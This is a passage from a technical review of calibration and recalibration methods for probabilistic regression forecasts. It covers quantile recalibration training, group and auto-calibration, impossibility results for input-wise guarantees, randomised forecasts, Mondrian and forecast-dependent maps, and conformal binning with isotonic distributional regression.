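where k is the original kernel density estimate. Dheur and Ben Taieb found that this gave a significantly lower NLL than cutting off the ends and rescaling. They also chose the amount of smoothing separately for each dataset, whereas in 2023 they had used one setting throughout.

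### Training the network together with its map

The main proposal of the 2024 study is Quantile Recalibration Training, which makes the recalibration map part of the model from the start. Each training step uses a batch of 512 examples and proceeds as follows:

1. The network outputs a predictive distribution for each example, and the algorithm computes the PIT values of the outcomes.
2. The algorithm fits the kernel map to these PIT values.
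3. It computes the NLL of the recalibrated forecasts on the same batch.
4. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce this NLL, taking into account that a change in the weights also changes the PIT values and hence the map.

After training, an ordinary recalibration on held-out data replaces the batch map and restores the finite-sample guarantee.

The loss for one example is

−log f(y) − log r(F(y)).

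The first term is the NLL of the network's own forecast. Averaged over many examples, the second term is minus the divergence of the PIT values from uniform. The method therefore minimises

NLL of the network − KL(PIT ‖ uniform),

whereas quantile regularisation minimises

NLL of the network + λ · KL(PIT ‖ uniform).

The signs are opposite, so one method seems to reward the miscalibration that the other penalises. Dheur and Ben Taieb acknowledge that this looks counter-intuitive, but the two methods use the network differently. Quantile regularisation issues the network's own forecasts, so these have to be calibrated, whereas Quantile Recalibration Training always applies a recalibration map first, so only the corrected forecasts need to be calibrated.

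For example, a network that outputs the squared CDF A² has an NLL 0.307 nats above that of the truth, but the second term of the new loss subtracts the same amount. Its total loss therefore equals that of a network that outputs A, which is reasonable because both give the same forecast after recalibration. The new loss stops penalising errors that the map will undo, but it doesn't reward miscalibration itself. With λ = 1, quantile regularisation would instead make the first network's loss 0.614 nats higher than the second's.

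The later form of quantile regularisation is meant to penalise the divergence of the PIT values from uniform, which equals minus their entropy. Both papers by Dheur and Ben Taieb print the entropy estimate without the minus sign it needs as a penalty. An implementation that minimises the printed formula would therefore push the PIT values away from uniform.

The experiment used the same 57 datasets, but the main results leave out the 13 with many repeated outcomes. Quantile Recalibration Training had a significantly lower NLL than ordinary training alone, ordinary training with recalibration, and quantile regularisation with recalibration. The three methods that ended with recalibration were about equally well calibrated, and all were better calibrated than ordinary training alone. No two methods differed significantly in CRPS.

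A plausible reason for the lower NLL is that the map supplies the shape that all forecasts share, leaving the network to learn what varies with the input. Results for other networks support this explanation. The advantage was largest when the network could predict only a single normal distribution, which is often the wrong shape. With a mixture of ten normals, the improvement over an uncorrected network was not significant, although the method still beat ordinary training followed by recalibration.

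Dheur and Ben Taieb also tested three versions of the method with parts removed or changed. One computed the map once before training and kept it fixed. Another recomputed the map at each step but ignored how changes in the weights would affect it. A third learned the map as a set of additional parameters instead of computing it from the PIT values. All three had a significantly worse NLL than the full method, and none had a better CRPS or PCE. To match the full method's NLL, training therefore has to account for how the weights affect the map, as well as recalibrate at every step.

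The method makes each training step up to about twice as long, because the kernel map compares every PIT value in the batch with every other. The method is also unsuitable for outcomes that take only a few values. The more often outcome values repeated, the more the NLL tended to fall and the CRPS to rise.

### Which forecasts gain most

Rumack and colleagues tested recalibration outside the standard benchmarks, on 27 influenza forecasting systems that had made weekly predictions for the United States and its regions over nine seasons. Many systems react too slowly, so their forecasts tend to be too low before the peak and too high after it. A single recalibration map for the whole season would average these errors, so Rumack and colleagues fitted a separate map for each week, using forecasts made within three weeks of the same date in other seasons.

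Their map is a weighted average of three maps: a smoothed empirical CDF, the CDF of a beta distribution, and the identity, which leaves the forecast unchanged. The weights maximise the log score on other seasons. Including the identity limits the harm to forecasts that need no correction. The beta map has two parameters and can represent overconfidence, underconfidence and bias. It needs little data, and fitting it to n independent PIT values of a perfect model raises the expected NLL by only about 1/n nats.

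The weighted map improved the average log score of almost all the systems for flu activity one to four weeks ahead. Averaged over the systems, recalibration improved the score about as much as shortening the forecast horizon by one week. Only about three-quarters of the systems improved for the start of the season and the timing and height of its peak. Each season has only one peak per region, so there were far fewer independent outcomes for fitting the map. The test was easier than real forecasting because the maps for early seasons used data from later ones.

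Gains in the CRPS are usually smaller. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* tests ordinary recalibration on eight tabular datasets. For a network trained on the CRPS, recalibration reduced the average gap between observed frequencies and quantile levels from 4.8 to 3.5 percentage points, but lowered the CRPS by only 0.5%. Further training with extra weight on high outcomes lowered the CRPS by 6.1%, and recalibrating that network brought the total reduction to 6.9%.

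The remaining gap of 3.5 points is mostly noise from the small calibration and test sets. With sets of these sizes, even the best possible recalibration method would leave an average gap of about 3.1 points across the eight datasets. The smallest dataset has about 55 calibration examples and 31 test examples.

Among time series foundation models, recalibration helped the worst calibrated most. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, isotonic recalibration on earlier forecasts removed between 51% and 62% of the pooled calibration error of Chronos-T5, TimesFM and Sundial. It removed between 9% and 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models, which were better calibrated. When the error was computed separately for each forecast horizon, 62% of model and dataset combinations improved, but the average error of the largest Moirai model fell by only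 0.5%. Recalibration can improve a well-calibrated model only slightly, and it still exposes the model to noise in the recalibration map and to changes in the data after calibration.

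## Calibrated on average but wrong for particular inputs

Suppose a model's inputs fall into two groups of equal size. In group A the PIT values are uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, and in group B they are uniform over the rest of [0, 1]. The pooled values are uniform on [0, 1], so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its central 50% interval, from the 25% to the 75% quantile, contains every outcome in group A and none in group B. The central 80% interval contains all the outcomes in A and 60% of those in B.

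Recalibration does not help, because the CDF of the pooled PIT values is R(p) = p, which leaves every forecast unchanged. More calibration data would only bring the estimated map closer to this one. The marginal guarantees still hold, because they average over test points from both groups.

A separate map for each group would remove the error. Group A's new 90% quantile would be the base model's 70% quantile, and group B's would be the base model's 95% quantile. If the day's forecast is normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the new 90% quantile would be 21.05 °C in A and 23.29 °C in B, instead of 22.56 °C in both. Separate maps would also double the predicted density at every outcome, which would lower the NLL by log 2, or 0.69 nats.

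Less contrived models have the same fault. In the earlier example of calm and stormy days, recalibration puts the 90% quantile 3.8 degrees above the forecast mean on both. That quantile is above 97% of temperatures on calm days but only 83% on stormy ones.

With the PIT score, the same map applies to every input, so it cannot correct errors that differ between inputs. For normal forecasts, it scales all intervals at a given level by the same factor, so it cannot change their order by width. If the model's forecast is wrongly less uncertain for one day than for another, that day still has the narrower interval after recalibration.

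### Uninformative uncertainty can look calibrated

In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) considered this a serious flaw in the definition of calibration that Kuleshov and colleagues used. They argued that recalibration can make practically any uncertainty estimate look calibrated, even one unrelated to the model's errors.

The forecast in their analytic example needs no recalibration. The outcome Y is always standard normal. The forecast is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, centred on zero with scale |Z|, where Z is a standard normal number drawn independently of Y. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers has a standard Cauchy distribution, so Y/|Z| does too, and the PIT values are exactly uniform. Yet the scale is random and carries no information about Y. The central 50%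 interval runs from −|Z| to |Z|, so it contains 8% of outcomes when |Z| is 0.1 and 95% when |Z| is 2.

In an experiment, Levi and colleagues drew inputs x between 0.1 and 1 and gave each outcome a mean and standard deviation both equal to x. They trained a network to predict the outcome, but its stated standard deviation was a random number between 1 and 10. After recalibration with the 2018 method, the reliability diagram was almost exactly diagonal, yet some intervals were still nearly ten times as wide as others because the stated standard deviations were random.

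They proposed a definition that compares predicted and actual errors at each level of stated uncertainty. For a predicted mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), it requires

E[(μ(X) − Y)² | σ(X) = σ] = σ² for every σ.

To measure the error, they sort the test points by σ(x) and divide them into N bins of equal size. In each bin j they compute the root of the average predicted variance, RMV(j), and the root-mean-square error of the predictions, RMSE(j). The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is

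ENCE = (1/N) Σⱼ |RMV(j) − RMSE(j)| / RMV(j).

This exposes the random standard deviations, because the actual errors are about the same size in every bin. But as Levi and colleagues acknowledge, a model that always states the same standard deviation can also have an ENCE of zero. They therefore also report how much the stated standard deviations vary, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

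The new definition also misses errors that PIT values reveal. Suppose that, for every input, temperatures average 3 degrees higher than predicted, with a standard deviation of 4. A stated standard deviation of 5 satisfies the definition, since 3² + 4² = 5², but only 23% of temperatures fall below the predicted median. Neither definition implies the other, so it makes sense to check both.

The criticism applies more to the definition than to the recalibration method. Levi and colleagues tested the method on a network that locates objects in photographs of road scenes and states a standard deviation for each coordinate. They compared it with their own method, which multiplies all standard deviations by one factor. The ENCE on validation data was:

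| Output | Before | One scaling factor | 2018 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

The 2018 method was better for positions and the scaling factor was better for sizes. Both worked because the network's predicted uncertainty was already informative and mostly too small by a similar proportion everywhere. The coefficient of variation stayed the same under both methods because each scales the standard deviations of all normal forecasts by the same factor.

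The printed objective for the scaling method has a minus sign where it should have a plus, so minimising it would drive the scaling factor to zero. The correct factor is the root-mean-square of the standardised residuals on the calibration set.

One reply to the criticism is that calibration was never meant to be the only criterion. Gneiting and colleagues had asked for the sharpest forecasts subject to calibration, and the Cauchy forecast fails by that standard. Its 80% intervals are 4.9 wide on average, compared with 2.6 for the true distribution. Its expected NLL is also 0.48 nats higher than the true distribution's. Reporting a proper scoring rule alongside the reliability diagram would reveal the problem, which the diagram alone would not show.

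The reply is sound for choosing between forecasts, but it is less helpful to someone who has only one forecast and wants to know whether to trust it on stormy days. They can't learn this from a score averaged over all days, and recalibrating with a single map makes the forecast calibrated on average without making the best use of the input. They need a forecast that meets a stronger kind of calibration.

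### Stronger kinds of calibration

All the stronger definitions require outcomes to match the forecasts within some part of the population as well as overall. They differ in which part:

| Kind of calibration | Where PIT values or outcomes must match the forecast | Weather example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic calibration | Over all cases together | The whole year |
| Group calibration | Within each group from a list fixed in advance | Each of the four seasons |
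| Adversarial group calibration | Within every group of inputs above a minimum size | Any set of weather conditions that covers a tenth of all days |
| Auto-calibration | Among all inputs that receive the same forecast | All days with the forecast "normal, mean 20, standard deviation 2" |
| Input-wise calibration | At each single input | Each possible set of weather readings |

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, order four of these kinds of calibration from strongest to weakest. Input-wise calibration implies adversarial group calibration, which implies group calibration. Group calibration implies probabilistic calibration if the groups divide up the whole population.

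Auto-calibration is the closest counterpart of calibration for classifiers. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, introduced the same condition for forecasts with densities and called it distribution calibration. If S is the forecast density at a random input, it requires

p(Y = y | S = s) = s(y) for every forecast s and outcome y.

If a model predicts a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 on each of a hundred days, the outcomes on those days should have that mean and standard deviation, apart from sampling noise.

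Auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration, because among inputs that share a forecast, a fraction p of outcomes fall below its p-quantile, and averaging over all forecasts gives p again. Levi and colleagues' example with random standard deviations shows that the converse is false.

Input-wise calibration implies auto-calibration, but group calibration and auto-calibration do not imply each other. Suppose the model with groups A and B issues the same forecast for every input. The pooled outcomes then follow that forecast exactly, so the model is auto-calibrated, although its 50% interval misses every outcome in B. The forecast that ignores the input is auto-calibrated for the same reason. A model can also be calibrated within each season without being auto-calibrated, if its errors on days with different forecasts cancel out within the season.

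Auto-calibration has a direct link to the log-likelihood. Song and colleagues split the expected NLL into two parts:

E[KL(p(Y | S) ‖ S)] + E[−log p(Y | S)].

The first part measures how far the distribution of outcomes with a given forecast differs from that forecast, and it is zero only for an auto-calibrated model. The second depends on how well the forecasts distinguish between cases. In the earlier example of two shops, one exact map removed 0.31 of the 0.40 nats of excess NLL. A correction that depended on the forecast could remove all 0.40, because the model's stated standard deviation, 10 or 100, identifies the shop.

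### Why no method can guarantee calibration for every input

Input-wise calibration would prevent errors at particular inputs, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees, for example, 90% coverage at almost every input for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability.

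To see why, take an input x and any temperature v, and imagine a second world that is the same as ours except that the temperature is always v when the input is extremely close to x. If that region is small enough, the data will almost never contain a point from it, so the method will almost always give the same interval at x in both worlds. The interval must contain v with a probability of at least 90% in the second world, and therefore at least about 90% in ours. This holds for every v, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

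If the outcome distribution changes smoothly with the input, such jumps are impossible, and methods that pool nearby inputs can approach the right coverage as the data grow. But smoothness is an assumption that one cannot confirm from a calibration set.

Zhao, Ma and Ermon prove that a finite dataset cannot even verify the input-wise calibration of a non-randomized forecast. If a test approves such a forecast with some probability, there is another distribution of outcomes under which the forecast is badly wrong at almost every input, yet the test approves it at least as often. One such distribution can be made by drawing a single outcome for each input in advance and fixing it. Each input appears at most once in the data, so nobody could notice that repeating it would always give the same outcome. The PIT value at each input is then a constant, and its distribution is at least 0.25 from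 uniform in Wasserstein distance.

A natural compromise is to require coverage within every group of inputs above a minimum size, but this is almost as hard. The simple way to keep the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population is to let at most αδ of all outcomes fall outside their intervals. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be no more than α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, this means using 99.5% intervals for every input.

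Barber and colleagues prove that no method can give intervals with an essentially shorter expected length than this simple solution or a randomised variant of it. For normal errors with constant variance, the 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than the 95% ones. They also need at least 199 calibration points to be finite, while the 95% intervals need only 19.

Restricting the groups makes the problem manageable. Barber and colleagues describe a method for any chosen collection of groups, such as all patients similar to a given one:

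1. For each group with enough calibration points, the method finds a high quantile of the absolute residuals in that group.
2. For a new input, it collects the quantiles of all the groups that contain the input.
3. It uses the largest of them as half the width of the interval.

The drawback is that each input gets the widest interval required by any group it belongs to. The amount of data needed depends on the complexity of the collection of groups, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. The collection of all balls in a space of d input variables has VC dimension d + 1. If the VC dimension is far smaller than δn/log² n, the intervals are nearly as short as the method could make them with full knowledge of the distribution. If the groups can separate almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every possible way, restricting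 the groups has no benefit.

Another approach is to assume more about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites Zhang and Candès (2024), who obtain approximate coverage for a given model and test input by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

### Randomised forecasts

Zhao, Ma and Ermon avoid the obstacle with a forecaster that draws a uniform random number r for each forecast and outputs a CDF that depends on both x and r. Input-wise calibration then means that, at each x, the PIT value is uniform over both r and the outcome.

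A forecaster is calibrated for each input if the PIT value of the actual outcome always equals r, the random number it draws. Suppose the temperature for some input is certain to be 20 degrees, and the forecaster issues normal distributions with standard deviation 2. If it draws r = 0.9, it should issue a mean of 17.44, so that 20 is the 90% quantile. If it draws r = 0.1, it should issue a mean of 22.56. Unlike input-wise calibration itself, this condition can be checked on ordinary data, because the check needs only one outcome per input.

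The forecaster doesn't know that the temperature will be 20, and may estimate 21 instead. If it doesn't randomise, the outcome is below its median every time. If it shifts its forecasts at random around 21 as just described, the outcome is below the median 69% of the time when the forecasts have a standard deviation of 2, and 54% when they have a standard deviation of 10. Randomisation hides a systematic error well only when the forecasts are wide compared with the error.

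To train a network, Zhao, Ma and Ermon minimise

(1 − α) · average of |PIT value − r| + α · NLL,

where the second term keeps the forecasts sharp. They point out that the method works best when the input nearly determines the outcome. With noisy outcomes, the first term asks for more than calibration needs, because the PIT value has to stay close to r for all likely outcomes. If temperatures vary by 2 degrees either side of 20, a normal forecast centred on 20 needs a standard deviation of about 16 degrees to keep the PIT value within 0.05 of 0.5.

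They tested the method on predictions of crime rates in US communities. More weight on the first term nearly always improved calibration in the worst groups but made the forecasts less sharp. Recalibration with the 2018 method improved calibration over the whole test set but not in the worst groups, as the two-group example would suggest. Some of the worst groups were ones a user might want to protect, defined by features such as racial composition or the share of immigrants.

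In a simulated lending market, the randomised forecasts were worse for a bank whose customers applied at random, but better when customers could predict the bank's mistakes and applied only if they stood to gain. Randomisation makes most sense in problems like the second case. But a patient who receives one random interval gains little from knowing that other draws would have erred in the opposite direction, and averaging the draws destroys the calibration.

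### Separate maps for separate groups

If the user can name the groups that matter, the simplest remedy is to recalibrate each one separately. Boström, Johansson and Löfström (2021), in *Mondrian conformal predictive distributions*, apply this to conformal predictive systems. Their version works as follows:

1. The user divides the possible inputs into categories, without looking at the calibration outcomes.
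2. Each category gets its own recalibration map, fitted only to the calibration points in it.
3. A new input gets the map of its category.

The rank argument applies within each category, so the finite-sample guarantees also hold there, with n replaced by the number of calibration points in the category. In the two-group example, calibrating within each category gives the separate maps for A and B.

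Besides known groups such as seasons, the categories can be bins of inputs. *Conformal Regressors and Predictive Systems*, a 2022 conference presentation, suggests binning inputs by an estimate of how difficult they are to predict. Boström and Johansson (2020) had pointed out in *Mondrian conformal regressors* that such estimates may be only weakly related to the true error. Binning is a good safeguard against this. If the stated standard deviations are random, as in the experiment of Levi and colleagues, the actual errors are similar in every bin. Separate maps then give nearly the same widths in all bins, which removes the spurious differences. Johansson, Löfström and Boström instead use a regression tree and attach a calibrated distribution or interval to each leaf.

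Fitting a separate map for each group leaves less data for each map. With 990 calibration points and one map, the true level of the recalibrated 90% quantile has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Splitting the points into ten categories of 99 raises this to three percentage points in each category and makes the band of Vovk and colleagues ten times as thick, at 0.01. Splitting is worthwhile only if the groups differ by more than this added noise. The calm and stormy days clearly do. With 500 points for each kind of day, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, while the common map is off by seven percentage points.

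### A map that depends on the forecast

When nobody has named the groups, the forecast itself can guide the correction. Song and colleagues give each forecast its own map, from a family with three parameters:

R(p) = S(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the map leaves the forecast unchanged. Raising c moves the forecast towards lower outcomes, and changing a and b alters its spread and skewness. A Gaussian process predicts all three parameters from the forecast's mean and standard deviation. Because most forecasts occur only once, the Gaussian process also uses the outcomes of similar forecasts.

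Song and colleagues demonstrated this method, GP-Beta, on artificial data scattered around two lines that gradually move apart. A linear regression predicted a single normal distribution centered halfway between them. Its forecasts were already close to calibrated overall, so isotonic recalibration hardly changed them. GP-Beta recovered the two peaks where the lines were far apart.

On six real datasets, GP-Beta almost always had a lower NLL than isotonic recalibration, partly because isotonic maps give less smooth densities. Isotonic recalibration raised the NLL of the linear regression on five of the six datasets. The pinball loss gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the density. For the linear regression, the largest version of GP-Beta had a pinball loss about 1% to 12% lower than isotonic recalibration on four datasets, and a higher loss on the other two. All the methods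 reused the base model's training data for recalibration, so the results do not show how they would compare if recalibrated on a separate calibration set.

Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, drop the recalibration map altogether. They treat the forecast as an input to a second model, which learns how outcomes are distributed given the forecast:

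1. For each calibration point, the algorithm records the forecast's quantiles at the levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.
2. It trains a small neural network that takes these nine numbers and a level τ, and outputs the τ-quantile of the outcome. The loss is the pinball loss at randomly chosen levels.
3. For a new input, it computes the nine quantiles of the base forecast and runs the network at every level of interest.

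If the network learned the exact distribution of outcomes for each base forecast, its forecasts would be auto-calibrated. Several base forecasts might lead to the same new forecast, but outcomes would follow the new forecast for each of them, and therefore also when they are pooled. The method accepts any kind of forecast, including a set of samples, whereas GP-Beta as published needs forecasts that are normal distributions.

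Kuleshov and Deshpande compared the methods on eight small datasets, with at most 500 points for recalibration. The table gives the average pinball loss over nine levels for a neural network with dropout:

| Dataset | Before | 2018 method | GP-Beta | Density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| boston | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| yacht | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
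| wine | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| crime | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| auto | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| cpu | 35.5 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 31.3 |
| bank | 46.0 | 44.1 | 41.1 | 39.2 |

Density estimation beat the 2018 method on seven datasets, although several of the differences are no larger than the reported uncertainties. The 11% improvement on the bank data and the loss on the cpu data are both clear. The loss contradicts the paper's statement that the new method was never worse.

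The most striking result was for Bayesian linear regression on the yacht data, where the pinball loss fell from 2.43 to 0.35, compared with 2.37 for the 2018 method. But the average error of the point predictions also fell, from 6.17 to 0.90, so the second model had mainly corrected the point predictions. A recalibrator that can change anything about a forecast has the advantage of making such corrections, but the lower loss does not show that calibration improved. Pinball loss depends on accuracy and sharpness as well as calibration, and Kuleshov and Deshpande did not measure auto-calibration separately in these experiments.

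The guarantees are weaker than those of conformal methods. If the network learns the distribution, the calibration error vanishes as the data grow, and the expected loss is then no worse than the base model's. For a finite calibration set, the paper gives only an unspecified bound, so a user with 500 points cannot compute how large the error might be. The network has more than 600 adjustable weights, more than the number of calibration points. Kuleshov and Deshpande report no significant overfitting, but it would be sensible to hold out some data to check.

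### Finite-sample guarantees conditional on the forecast

Allen and colleagues showed in 2025 that conformal methods can also give finite-sample guarantees for auto-calibration. Their theorem assumes that the procedure is calibrated in-sample, meaning that if one fits it to a dataset and draws a case at random from that dataset, the forecast for that case is calibrated.

Exchangeability makes in-sample calibration useful, even though overfitted models also look good on their training data. The new case is in effect a random draw from all n + 1 cases, so a forecast fitted to all of them and calibrated in-sample would be calibrated for it. This is also why the band of Vovk and colleagues contains a calibrated forecast. Because the new outcome is unknown, the method fits a forecast for every possible outcome and reports the band between the lowest and highest CDFs.

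The argument applies to any kind of calibration that the procedure has in-sample. For example, if the procedure is auto-calibrated in-sample, its band contains an auto-calibrated forecast. This does not contradict the impossibility results, because the guarantee is conditional on the forecast, not on the input.

Allen and colleagues prove that the only procedures auto-calibrated in-sample on every dataset are those that divide the cases into bins and give every case in a bin the empirical distribution of that bin's outcomes as its forecast. The bins can come from clustering the inputs or from a base model's predictions.

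Mondrian systems also use bins, but they let forecasts differ within a bin, so errors can cancel there, which is why Allen and colleagues call the Mondrian guarantee weaker. Conformal binning avoids this cancellation but discards whatever the model knows about differences within a bin. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 degrees and the predictions in each bin are spread evenly over a range of 4 degrees. The forecast's standard deviation is then 2.31 degrees, which is 15% too large. Halving the range reduces the excess to 4% but doubles the number of bins. The band's thickness in a bin with m calibration points is usually 1/(m + 1), so twice as many bins need about twice as much data for the same thickness.

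Their other system avoids fixed bins by using isotonic distributional regression (IDR). IDR orders the inputs by an index, such as a model's point prediction, and assumes that a higher index makes high outcomes more likely. For each threshold y, it marks each calibration outcome as 1 if it is at most y and 0 otherwise, then fits a non-increasing curve to the marks by isotonic regression. Unlike the sorted PIT values in the 2018 method, the marks are not already in order, so the regression merges neighboring inputs into bins, which can differ from one threshold to the next.

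If the index comes from separate training data, computing the band takes only two fits, one with the new outcome set below all the others and one with it set above them. Even if the assumption about the index is false, the band is guaranteed to contain a forecast with isotonic calibration, Allen and colleagues' term for a property slightly weaker than auto-calibration. Isotonic calibration implies calibration at each temperature threshold, which the online method of Deshpande and colleagues is designed to achieve.

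The weak point is the thickness of the band. The theorem bounds its average by 14n^(−1/6), where n is the number of calibration points. This is 4.4 for 1,000 points, but no band can be thicker than 1, so the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 7.5 million. If outcomes do rise with the index and some further conditions hold, the bound improves to the order of n^(−1/3), or 0.1 for 1,000 points, ignoring constants. The standard conformal band would have a thickness of 0.001 for the same number of points.

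In practice the bands were much thinner than the general bound. When Allen and colleagues predicted how long patients would stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units, the thickness was usually close to zero. In 54 of 77,312 forecasts it reached 1, which makes the band useless. Bands tend to be thick for inputs unlike those in the calibration data, so users can spot unfamiliar cases by the thickness, which they cannot do with the standard band. But a thick band does not imply a poor forecast. On temperature data, thickness had little association with the CRPS.

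Whether the stronger guarantee improves the forecasts depends on the data. Allen and colleagues compared binning and IDR with a conformal version of least squares in a simulation where the true standard deviation rose from about 1 to more than 10 across the inputs. All three had the right coverage overall. The least-squares intervals were too wide where outcomes were predictable and too narrow where they were not, while binning and IDR had roughly the right coverage throughout. They found the same pattern in the intensive care data.

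Least squares is a weak baseline because its intervals barely adapt to the input. Conformalised quantile regression, which has no such conditional guarantee, scored almost the same as binning and IDR on the intensive care data. At 35 European weather stations, where the spread of temperatures hardly depended on the forecast, all three systems performed about equally well, and the IDR intervals were slightly wider than the others.
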